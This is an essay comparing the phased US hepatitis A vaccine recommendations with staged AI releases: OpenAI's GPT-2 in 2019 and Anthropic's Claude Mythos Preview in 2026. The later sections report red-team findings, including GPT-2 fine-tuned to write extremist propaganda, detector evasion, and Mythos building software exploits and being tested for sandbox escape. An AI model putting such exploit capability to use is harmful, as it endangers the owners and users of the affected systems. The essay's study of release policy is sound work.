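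A second way to estimate the effect of vaccination is to compare states. Between the 1990–1997 baseline and 2003, the hepatitis A rate fell by 88% in the seventeen states covered by the 1999 advice, to 2.5 per 100,000, and by 53% elsewhere, to 2.7. If the rate in the seventeen states would also have fallen by 53% without the advice, it would have been about 10 in 2003, and the national rate would have been about 5 instead of 2.6. On this calculation, vaccination prevented roughly half of the cases that would otherwise have occurred in 2003, but it explains only about 30% of the national fall since the 1990s.

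The two methods give different estimates mainly because of the states that were not vaccinating. Their rate halved although hardly any of their young children had received the vaccine. If that was just the disease's natural cycle, the lower estimate is about right. But vaccination elsewhere may have caused some of the fall by reducing the number of infected people arriving from Arizona or California. *The United States and Canada as a coupled epidemiological system* offers some support for this. It modelled transmission between the two countries and concluded that US vaccination might partly explain the fall in Canada's rates since the mid-1990s. If so, vaccination in one state can presumably lower rates in neighbouring states too.

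The choice of states could also bias the comparison in the other direction. ACIP chose the seventeen states because their rates had been high, and places chosen at a high point tend to improve afterwards even without intervention. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The highest rates had been concentrated in the West and Southwest since the 1960s, and the worst-affected states had stayed above the national average even in their better years. By 2003 the seventeen states had a slightly lower rate than the rest of the country, which had not happened during earlier ordinary dips.

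The ages of the patients also suggest that vaccination caused the decline. Rates fell by 87% among people aged 2 to 18 and by 69% among people over 18, and children's share of cases dropped from 35% to 19%. A separate modelling study cited by CDC estimated that vaccination had prevented 97,800 cases between 1995 and 2001, including 39% of those that would otherwise have occurred in 2001. It attributed more than a third of the prevented cases to herd immunity, the protection unvaccinated people get when fewer people around them can carry the virus.

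Herd immunity may also explain why the fall was so fast. In 1999 CDC based its cost estimates on a steady decline over 30 years, as one age group after another received the vaccine. Most of the decline took about five years, with only moderate coverage. Either vaccinating children protected far more people than CDC had assumed or the natural cycle contributed a lot, and probably both are true. It seems safe to say that vaccination caused a substantial part of the fall, but not to give a single percentage.

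We cannot judge from the comparison between states whether starting with seventeen states was better than starting with all fifty, because no country ran that experiment. But the phasing made the vaccine's effect easier to measure, because the other two-thirds of the population served as a rough comparison group. A staged release of an AI model could offer the same advantage if someone recorded attacks on organisations with early access and on similar organisations without it.

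By 2004 the 1999 recommendations no longer matched where hepatitis A was occurring. CDC said about two-thirds of cases came from states where ACIP had not recommended vaccinating children, and Hispanic children in those states had the highest rate of any group. CDC also warned that rates in those states might rise again, because past waves had always been followed by others and few children there had been vaccinated.

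## All young children, then those who had been missed: 2006, the catch-up recommendation and the 2026 dispute

In 2006 ACIP recommended hepatitis A vaccine for every American child aged 12 to 23 months, and CDC called this the final step in its strategy for children. But in 2019 ACIP also recommended it for older children and teenagers who had missed it. By then outbreaks had killed nearly 200 people. In January 2026 federal officials tried to end the recommendation for all children, and a federal court suspended the change ten weeks later.

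### What made the 2006 recommendation possible

The main practical obstacle disappeared in 2005, when the vaccine became available for children from 12 months. Doctors already saw most children for other vaccines at around that age. Studies had shown that giving hepatitis A vaccine at the same visit as others, including the measles, polio and whooping cough vaccines, did not weaken the response to any of them. Starting at 12 months also avoided most of the interference from mothers' antibodies, which most infants have lost by their first birthday.

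Officials also needed to know how long protection would last. A vaccine that wore off after 15 years might only postpone the illness to an age when it is more serious. By 2006 researchers had followed one group of vaccinated children for nine years without finding a case. Models of how fast antibodies decline suggested that protection could last at least 14 to 20 years in children. This left some doubt, but later evidence showed that some people vaccinated between the ages of three and six still had antibodies after 22 years.

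There was also more evidence on safety. Manufacturers had sold about 50 million doses in the United States, and the national reporting system had received 871 reports of serious health problems after vaccination, fewer than two per 100,000 doses sold. CDC could not tell whether the vaccine had caused any of them.

Results from the seventeen states covered by the 1999 advice showed that vaccinating children worked, but undermined the case for choosing where to vaccinate by past rates. Rates had become similar across the country, and the counties with the most hepatitis A changed from year to year, so ACIP could not simply draw up a new list of places. Some of the remaining risk had little to do with where a child lived. More than a quarter of cases in children under 15 were linked to international travel, and in one San Diego study two-thirds of Hispanic children with hepatitis A had recently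 been to Mexico.

CDC's economic analysis supported a national programme, although the result depended heavily on what the analysts counted. They modelled the roughly four million children born in the United States in 2005 to age 95 or death. Vaccinating all of them at age one, rather than none, would prevent 183,806 infections and 32 deaths, at a cost of $24,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is equivalent to one year in full health.

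Many children were already getting the vaccine, however, so the more useful comparison was with actual coverage in 2003. On that basis, nationwide vaccination cost $73,000 per QALY. This figure was higher probably because most of the additional children lived in places where hepatitis A had been less common. When the analysts also counted infections prevented in people outside this group, the cost fell to $1,000 per QALY, so most of the economic case rested on herd immunity.

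It is harder to say whether ACIP should have recommended nationwide vaccination sooner. CDC's *Evidence to Recommendations for Use of Hepatitis A Vaccine Catch-up* cites a model by Dhankhar and colleagues (2015) in which vaccinating children nationwide saved money compared with a regional policy. But the model predicted 27 cases per 100,000 people by 2020, while CDC's figure for that year, corrected for unreported cases, was 1.71. Because the model overestimated the disease by a factor of about 16, it probably also overestimated the savings from preventing it.

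### Fewer infections and fewer immune adults

As the virus became rarer, fewer children gained lifelong immunity by catching it. The youngest were vaccinated instead, but many people already past the recommended age were neither infected nor vaccinated. By 2019 CDC had concluded that a growing share of adults, including those in their twenties, had no protection.

Fewer childhood infections did leave more adults without immunity, but vaccination probably contributed only a little to this. In a national survey from 1988 to 1994, before the vaccine was on sale in the United States, about 81% of people in their twenties and 67% of people in their forties had no antibodies to the virus. Among people over 70 the figure was 25%, presumably because they grew up when infection was much more common.

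An estimate cited by CDC, of 271,000 infections a year on average between 1980 and 1999, gives a rough upper bound on the vaccine's contribution to adult susceptibility. If vaccination had stopped every infection at that rate between 1996 and 2016, about 5.4 million people would have missed natural immunity, which is less than 2% of the population. Many of them would have had the vaccine instead. The effect was larger among people who were children in the late 1990s, since children under ten had most of the infections. Still, most American adults were susceptible to hepatitis A long before childhood vaccination began.

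### The outbreaks that began in 2016

In 2016 health departments began to identify large outbreaks that spread from person to person, mainly among people who used drugs or were homeless. By 14 June 2019, 23 states had reported 20,133 cases, 11,595 hospital admissions and 191 deaths, and the outbreaks were still going on. In states that published ages, the median age of patients was in the thirties. Among Americans aged 30 to 39, the rate of reported cases rose from 0.92 per 100,000 in 2016 to 2.07 in 2017.

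These patients were much sicker than earlier ones. About 58% went to hospital, compared with 11% to 22% of patients before the vaccine, and nearly 1% died, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% in the older national figures. Age explains some of the difference, and existing liver disease, which is common among people who inject drugs, probably explains some more. Health departments may also have missed many mild cases among people who rarely see a doctor, which would make the disease look more severe than it was.

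The cases among drug users should not have been very surprising. ACIP had recommended vaccinating them since 1996, and by 2006 CDC knew that outbreaks among them were becoming more frequent. Methamphetamine users had accounted for up to 48% of cases in some of these outbreaks.

### Why the advice did not reach drug users

ACIP had identified the right people, but few of them seem to have had the vaccine. The exact number is unknown because in 2006, a decade after first recommending vaccination for drug users, CDC had no data on how many had received it. In its 2019 review, CDC said only that vaccination of at-risk adults had been poor.

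Advice based on risk requires a doctor to know that the patient is at risk. People who use illegal drugs have good reasons not to mention it, and CDC listed drug use among the risk factors that patients often don't disclose. They also have to see a doctor, then return months later for a second dose. The federal programme that supplies free vaccine covers only children, and adults have no equivalent of a school to check whether they have been vaccinated. A small organisation that qualifies for a defensive AI tool but has nobody to run it would be in a similar position.

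By contrast, the medical record shows when a child is one year old, and the parents are usually coming in anyway. This is a strong practical argument for recommending a vaccine to everyone of a certain age, even when most of the danger falls on a few. Some of today's toddlers will use drugs or become homeless as adults, and nobody can tell now which ones. If everyone has had the vaccine, they will already be immune.

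In October 2018 ACIP tried to improve its advice for adults by voting to make homelessness a reason for vaccination in its own right. Homelessness is usually easier to establish than drug use, and health workers can offer the vaccine to everyone at a shelter without asking who uses drugs. People who sleep outside also have less access to toilets and clean water, so they have fewer other ways to protect themselves.

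### The catch-up recommendation

In 2006, ACIP said doctors could consider vaccinating anyone aged 2 to 18 who had missed the vaccine, but it did not recommend doing so routinely. In 2019 it voted to recommend catch-up vaccination for everyone in that age range, and CDC published the recommendation in 2020.

Many teenagers had already caught up. CDC's figures for those aged 13 to 17 were:

| Group | At least one dose | At least two doses |
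|---|---|---|
| All states, 2008 | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| All states, 2017 | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| States where routine vaccination began only in 2006, 2017 | 71% | 61% |

Nearly all the teenagers in the 2017 survey were already too old for the 2006 recommendation when it came out. The 1999 advice had covered some of them, but that does not explain the high coverage in the states in the last row. Most of the teenagers in those states must have been vaccinated after the recommended age, under advice that only allowed it.

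CDC took the figures as strong evidence that parents wanted the vaccine. The evidence may be weaker than that, because 21 states required the vaccine for day care, school or both by 2018, and some parents were presumably just complying. Doctors' computer systems may also have raised uptake. Of 30 vaccination registries that CDC considered, 27 already treated the optional vaccine as routine, flagging an 18-year-old who had never had it as due for it.

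The economic case was much weaker for catch-up than it had been for vaccinating toddlers. In a model by Hankin-Wei and colleagues (2016), vaccinating children at age 10 cost about $452,000 per QALY. The most cost-effective age was 12, at $189,000, partly because children that age are due for other vaccines, so the visit costs can be shared.

CDC gave several reasons for going ahead anyway. The model used disease rates from 2008 to 2012, before the outbreaks, and the national rate had since doubled. It also left out herd immunity, which had greatly changed the 2006 estimate. These are good reasons to think the true cost was lower, although CDC did not calculate by how much.

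CDC's argument about cost is less convincing. It said that costs would be more favourable now because coverage was already high, leaving fewer teenagers to vaccinate. That does lower the total cost, and getting 80% of teenagers fully vaccinated would take roughly $96 million, split between private payers and the government. But vaccinating fewer people also prevents fewer infections, so each dose is no better value. It may even be worse value, because an unvaccinated teenager surrounded by vaccinated ones is less likely to catch the virus.

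ACIP also acted without direct evidence about catch-up programmes. CDC's summary includes no studies of their effectiveness, and officials did not use their usual system for grading evidence. They relied instead on the vaccine's record, which seems reasonable because it had been in use for more than 20 years. In a 2014 survey, 96% of paediatricians and 79% of family doctors said that checking and vaccinating children at routine visits would be very feasible. Their most common worry was that teenagers don't come in often enough.

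### The adults whom catch-up left out

The catch-up recommendation only covered people up to age 18, while the typical outbreak patient was in their thirties, so it could do little directly for the people then falling ill. An 18-year-old vaccinated in 2020 will not turn 30 until 2032. Adults could still get the vaccine if they asked for it, but ACIP still recommended it to them mainly on the basis of risk, the approach that had already worked badly.

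Someone who was 35 in 2019 had been 15 in 1999 and 22 in 2006. No routine recommendation had included them unless they had lived in one of the states or communities covered by the earlier advice. The phased rollout therefore had a drawback that did not become visible for 20 years.

If ACIP had recommended the vaccine for everyone aged 2 to 18 in 1996, it would have covered people who were up to 38 when the outbreaks began. About half of the outbreak patients were probably in that age range. If only 36% of them had received a dose, the share of teenagers who had one in 2008, and it had protected 94% of recipients, as in the Thai trial, vaccination would have prevented about 17% of the outbreak cases, or roughly 3,400 of the 20,133. With the 2017 coverage of 77%, it would have prevented about 7,300.

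These estimates could easily be too high or too low. Teenagers who later used drugs or became homeless may have been less likely than others to get vaccinated, which would make the benefit smaller, while herd immunity would make it larger. A campaign in 1996 would also have had to reach more than 60 million children, and three years later states like Oregon were still struggling to pay for a smaller programme. ACIP could hardly have justified that expense by predicting outbreaks in 2016. A firm catch-up recommendation in 2006 would have cost less and reached people who were up to 28 when the outbreaks began.

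### The attempt to end universal vaccination in 2026

On 5 January 2026 CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, approved a new childhood schedule that reduced the number of immunisations recommended for all children from 17 to 11. Hepatitis A vaccine was no longer among them. CDC would recommend it for children at high risk, and doctors and parents would decide case by case for other children, an arrangement called shared clinical decision-making. Insurers and federal programmes would still pay for the vaccine, according to the *Fact Sheet* from HHS, CDC's parent department.

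For hepatitis A, this was close to a return to the approach of 1996, when ACIP chose most recipients because they were at unusual risk. But the officials who made the change did not go through ACIP. President Trump had asked for a review on 5 December 2025, and the heads of three other federal health agencies sent O'Neill their proposal a month later. In *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the childhood schedule. In a separate analysis, it noted that CDC had not explained why it left the committee out.

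The government took its reasons from *Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (Høeg and Kulldorff, 2026), a review by two federal health officials. They argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than comparable countries, that public trust was falling, and that researchers had not studied vaccine safety well enough. Hepatitis A vaccine lost its recommendation for all young children because not all 20 comparison countries recommend it.

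None of these arguments was mainly about hepatitis A. The Congressional Research Service found that the assessment contained limited information about how common the diseases were in the United States and almost none about the American health care system. It was also unclear how the comparison countries had been chosen. The American College of Physicians made a related objection to a later order based on the same assessment. Its president, Jan Carney, said that experts had designed the American schedule for a large, diverse population with uneven access to care, according to HealthDay's *Trump signs order calling for fewer childhood vaccines*.

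HHS pointed out that confidence in US public health had fallen from 72% to 40% between 2020 and 2024, and that uptake of childhood vaccines had also declined. This makes it plausible that distrust leads some parents to refuse vaccines, but it does not show that recommending fewer vaccines would win those parents back.

A better argument for the change is that hepatitis A is now rare and seldom makes a small child seriously ill. A parent who considers only the next few years of a healthy toddler's life could reasonably decide that the vaccine offers little. But ACIP never recommended it mainly for its short-term benefit to the child. Vaccinated toddlers do not infect their parents, and they grow into immune adults. A conversation about one child's risks will tend to leave out both benefits.

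HHS also said that shared decision-making suits vaccines for which officials cannot clearly define who will benefit. The hepatitis A vaccine fits that description quite well, since the source of so many infections was unknown. But ACIP had reasoned that if nobody can tell who will be exposed, the safest course is to vaccinate everyone.

Medical groups objected to both the process and the substance. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) explained that before 2025 ACIP had reserved shared decision-making for vaccines that would help some individuals but were unlikely to have much effect on the whole population. Hepatitis A vaccine would not qualify by that standard, given what happened in the states that vaccinated children after 1999. The AAFP added that no medical organisation had endorsed the new schedule. Consultant360 reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics would keep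 publishing its own recommendations, including routine vaccination against hepatitis A.

Nelson and Ward made the most specific objection, in an article that ContagionLive (2026) summarised in May. They warned that ending routine vaccination would leave more people susceptible and lead to more outbreaks. The outbreaks after 2016 give this prediction some support, because they showed how much damage the virus can do among unvaccinated adults even when the national rate of hepatitis A is low.

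### The court case and the executive orders

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups challenged the new schedule in court on 17 February. On 16 March Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended it. He also suspended the appointments of 13 ACIP members chosen by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and votes the committee had taken under Kennedy. Murphy found that Kennedy had not followed a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Routine hepatitis A vaccination at 12 to 23 months therefore remains federal advice.

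The government appealed on 29 April, but only against the suspension of the 13 members. Its lawyers stated in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the earlier vaccine schedule would continue whatever happened in the appeal. A victory could still give Kennedy a working committee, which might then vote for changes similar to those in the January schedule.

President Trump meanwhile issued two executive orders. Some accounts mention an order in June, but this seems to be the one he signed on 29 May, which the *Federal Register* published on 3 June. In *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations With Best Practices* (White House, 2026), Trump called the Høeg and Kulldorff assessment a "guiding resource" and told CDC and ACIP to review it and update the schedule as far as the law allowed. ACIP could do little, because the court's ruling had left it with too few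 members to vote.

On 10 August Trump went further and declared a set of recommendations himself. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) lists hepatitis A vaccine under both high-risk groups and shared decision-making, as in January. Trump told federal agencies to promote the list within the law and advised states to consider it when setting school requirements. The order also called for doctors to give each childhood vaccine at a separate visit where feasible. That would undo one of the practical advantages of 2006, when doctors could finally give hepatitis A vaccine at the same visit as other vaccines.

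The August order has probably changed little so far. *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, judged an immediate or sweeping effect unlikely because courts had blocked similar moves and states were increasingly setting their own policies. Healthcare Purchasing News' *President Trump Issues Executive Order to Update U.S. Childhood Vaccine Schedule* had already counted at least 23 states, plus Washington, DC, that said they would follow other recommendations. Two weeks after the order, Kennedy asked the public to comment on whether to reclassify vaccines (Dunleavy, 2026, *After Trump order, RFK Jr. seeks input on US pediatric vaccine recommendations*).

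A group of states is also suing in California. In September a federal judge there let the case proceed, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. The judge found that the states had plausibly claimed the cuts could raise their health care costs and force them to adjust their laws.

An appeals court in Boston heard the appeal over ACIP's members on 6 October. Some of the judges seemed doubtful about Murphy's order. Raymond reported that the chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. Andrew Pincus, a lawyer for the medical groups, asked the court to keep the block in place to protect public health. By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings since the March ruling and was likely to cancel a third. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

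### The effect on hepatitis A so far

No one seems to have published a measurement of the January change's effect on hepatitis A. This is unsurprising, because the new schedule was in force for only ten weeks, and even if many parents had skipped the vaccine in that time, most of the resulting infections in toddlers would have gone unnoticed. The first sign of trouble would probably be lower vaccination rates, followed perhaps years later by illness in older children and adults.

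Past evidence conflicts on how far vaccination would fall if the January schedule came back. In 2004, coverage of young children in states that ACIP had only asked to consider the vaccine was half that in states where it recommended routine vaccination. But coverage of teenagers reached 77% by 2017 under equally permissive advice. By then the vaccine was familiar, registries prompted doctors to give it, and many states required it. Coverage would probably fall less where those supports remained.

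If federal and state advice continue to differ, researchers could compare vaccination rates in states that follow the federal schedule with rates in states that don't, much as CDC did after 1999. The comparison would be less reliable this time because states are choosing for themselves, whereas ACIP chose the 1999 states by their disease rates. States that reject the federal advice may already have parents who are more willing to vaccinate.

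## GPT-2 in 2019: an early staged release of a language model

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, as four successive versions, and anyone could download each version as soon as it came out. In the hepatitis A rollout, by contrast, ACIP recommended much the same vaccine to more and more people.

GPT-2 is long obsolete, but its release is still a useful case. OpenAI explained what it feared, gathered evidence during the delay, and then published that evidence and its reasons for continuing the release. The vaccine rollout might be a precedent for roughly this way of making decisions.

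### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. If a user typed an opening sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it often did badly on technical ones. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages.

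AI researchers at the time normally published their models along with their papers, so withholding one was unusual. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews and describes how OpenAI reached the decision. Staff who tried the model wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text", and they were thinking about misinformation in recent US elections. They were not sure how dangerous the model was, and they also wanted to set an example. A senior employee told Shevlane that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered.

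OpenAI worked out its release plan as it went. In February it published only a small version of GPT-2 and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began calling the process a "staged release."

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
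| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

OpenAI at first gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions than it did later. It released smaller versions first because it reasoned that a smaller model writes less coherent text, which makes it less useful to a propagandist, and that people's experience with each version could inform the decision about the next size. The licence asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly, but Shevlane doubts that this was legally enforceable.

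### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. The University of Oregon studied biases in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect that output. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies worked more directly on misuse.

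At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and asked people whether the results were credible. In an early round, the researchers hand-picked the most readable samples, and people found those from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, gives a figure of around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. Kreps and McCain then replaced the hand-picking with an automatic filter and scored credibility out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away.

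The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. It soon produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI also built a detector, which identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of human and machine-written texts. On a website where only one article in 100 came from a machine, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would produce mostly false alarms. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Further training could also help GPT-2's text evade detection. When OpenAI's researchers trained the model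 further on Amazon reviews without updating an earlier, simpler detector, that detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people talking about misusing the model, mainly for spam and phishing, but no sign that they were writing the code to do it. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning.

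### Why it published the full model

OpenAI announced in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also said that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, and that motivated people could build their own copy anyway. Solaiman and colleagues added that developers had put the smaller versions to good use, for example in code-completion tools.

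The argument about credibility is weaker than it looks, because the full model scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million-parameter version but 0.84 above the 355-million one. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can find every step small even when the total increase is large.

Other findings supported more caution. People believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and the detector was not good enough to use alone. OpenAI published anyway, partly to give other developers an example of a completed staged release. In August it had said it would publish within a few months unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. So OpenAI used the evidence mainly to check for reasons to stop, and it did not say in advance how much misuse, or how high a credibility score, would have been enough. ACIP had more positive evidence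 when it widened its advice in 1999, because outbreaks had stopped in communities that vaccinated most of their children.

### What the lack of visible misuse could mean

The delay may not be what held propagandists back. The 355-million-parameter version was available from May and the 774-million-parameter version from August, and readers found the larger one almost as credible as the full model. If propagandists had only lacked a good enough model, some of them should have tried these versions, but OpenAI saw no sign that any did. The delay may still have done some good by giving the public time to become more sceptical of what they read, which was one of OpenAI's hopes, but OpenAI did not report measuring this.

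It seems more likely that GPT-2 was not very useful to wrongdoers. Getting good text usually took several tries, and OpenAI found that producing convincing messages in bulk still required a lot of human supervision. Later events fit this explanation. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, and that much larger ones were freely available. Looking back on the decision that year, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compared predicting AI risks to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

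Some misuse may also have gone unseen. OpenAI was watching public forums, where governments and professional criminals do not usually plan. The company acknowledged this limit and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. An absence of incidents is generally weak evidence, and here it provides almost no information about the most skilled attackers.

These explanations are harder to separate because OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 to everyone on the same day. There was no comparison group like the states that the 1999 vaccine advice left out.

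OpenAI's caution may have drawn attention to misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought that forum discussions of misuse were a response to press coverage of the February announcement, and these discussions had declined by mid-May.

### The copies

OpenAI did not control how long the delay lasted, because other people could build similar models. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two recent master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports that the students had no previous experience of language modelling. On standard tests, their copy was generally a little worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model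 that was easier to steer. The last stage of OpenAI's release therefore withheld very little, since an attacker could have downloaded a near-equivalent almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full model.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months. Several companies cooperated, with Hugging Face and AI21 Labs holding back their larger models and Nvidia keeping the parameters of an even bigger one private, although it published its training code.

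Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had copied the full model and intended to publish it. He spoke with OpenAI but was not quite persuaded to hold back. He changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm but that the habit of caution was worth protecting. In *Addendum*, Leahy explained that his copy was weaker than he had thought, but that he would still keep it private, partly because it might help someone build a better one faster.

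Leahy and the Brown students both relied on free computing power from Google. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how easily people could train such models on its chips. A developer who withholds a model may therefore have to worry about both rival developers and companies that profit when others copy the model.

The restrictions also encouraged copying. The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it from OpenAI. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI found OpenAI's access too limited for their work, so they built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and used it to study how to detect such text. They first gave the largest version to researchers who asked by email, then published it in September.

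Both teams argued that defenders needed large models because a model that can write fake text is also good at recognising it. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and RoBERTa outperformed a GPT-2 model of equal size. The detector needed samples of GPT-2's writing for training, but OpenAI had already published such samples in May without releasing the full model. Defenders may therefore sometimes be able to prepare without access to the model they are defending against.

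### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, reported that much of the academic reaction expressed this suspicion. OpenAI added to the distrust by letting a few journalists use the full model before outside scientists could. The digital rights group EFF blamed this decision for alarmist coverage, including one headline about a "robot apocalypse".

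OpenAI replied that it was running an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Clark argued that people who might one day build far more powerful systems would need past examples to learn from, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. The article also quoted more measured critics, including Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staging had done little because the model was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

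Shevlane's interviews support OpenAI's account to some extent, since staff told him privately that the staged release was partly a symbolic gesture. That motive differs from marketing, though outsiders could hardly tell the two apart. Shevlane points out that a laboratory warning of a new and dangerous capability in its model is also claiming credit for a breakthrough. Any company that announces a model too dangerous to release is likely to be suspected of marketing, even if the danger is real.

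### From larger models to wider access

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service so the company could stage access by user and function and monitor how people used the model. GPT-3 also cost far more to train, so most students could not afford to reproduce it.

When a developer releases a model to some users before others, somebody has to choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, proposed giving this job to a neutral board. Outside testers might otherwise worry that the developer would cut off their access if they published unflattering results. A board might also choose a more varied group, who would discover more of the ways people use a model. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, and there were only four.

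In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors the safety practices of AI companies, questioned whether staged release was still worth much. He said the term had become vague and, for a model that people use online, meant little more than releasing it narrowly at first and fixing problems before expanding access. Most new models were then only slightly better than existing ones, so he saw little need to introduce them gradually. He also thought staging would be unnecessary if a company tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, left a margin for error, made its safeguards hard to bypass and monitored for misuse.

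But Stein-Perlman did not think any company was doing all of this very well, and he expected staging to matter more once a small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible. He tentatively suggested that companies first release their most advanced models without letting customers fine-tune them (train them further) or use powerful scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks). The limit on scaffolding is hard to enforce because customers usually build their own. Alternatively, companies could at first give fuller access only to trusted users, or to so few others that staff could watch them closely.

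These conditions require more than OpenAI did with GPT-2, which it could not monitor once people had downloaded it. They also suggest that staging is most worthwhile when a model is much more capable than its predecessors and its developer doubts its own safeguards. Mythos, which worried Anthropic enough to lead to Project Glasswing, fits that description much better than GPT-2 did.

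## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: a model given first to about fifty organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. It gave the model to eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations, about 50 in all. The programme, called Project Glasswing, aimed to let these organisations find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

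With GPT-2, OpenAI had been guessing about misuse. Anthropic had already seen its model break into software.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Security researchers distinguish between finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and building an exploit, the code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Anthropic describes this test as 250 trials in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a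 model, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72%.

The test was easier than attacking a real browser because the researchers supplied crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the researchers removed those flaws.

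Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Some of the flaws it found were very old. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

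Perhaps the most worrying result for misuse involved Anthropic engineers with no formal security training. They asked the model to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, left it overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

Outside testers also found limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit, so it may be able to do more than these failures suggest.

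### Why Anthropic withheld it

The model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for its limited release, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they had from fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. In the short run, they thought attackers might benefit more if developers released such models carelessly.

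The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack, so Anthropic could not simply leave it out. The same improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws.

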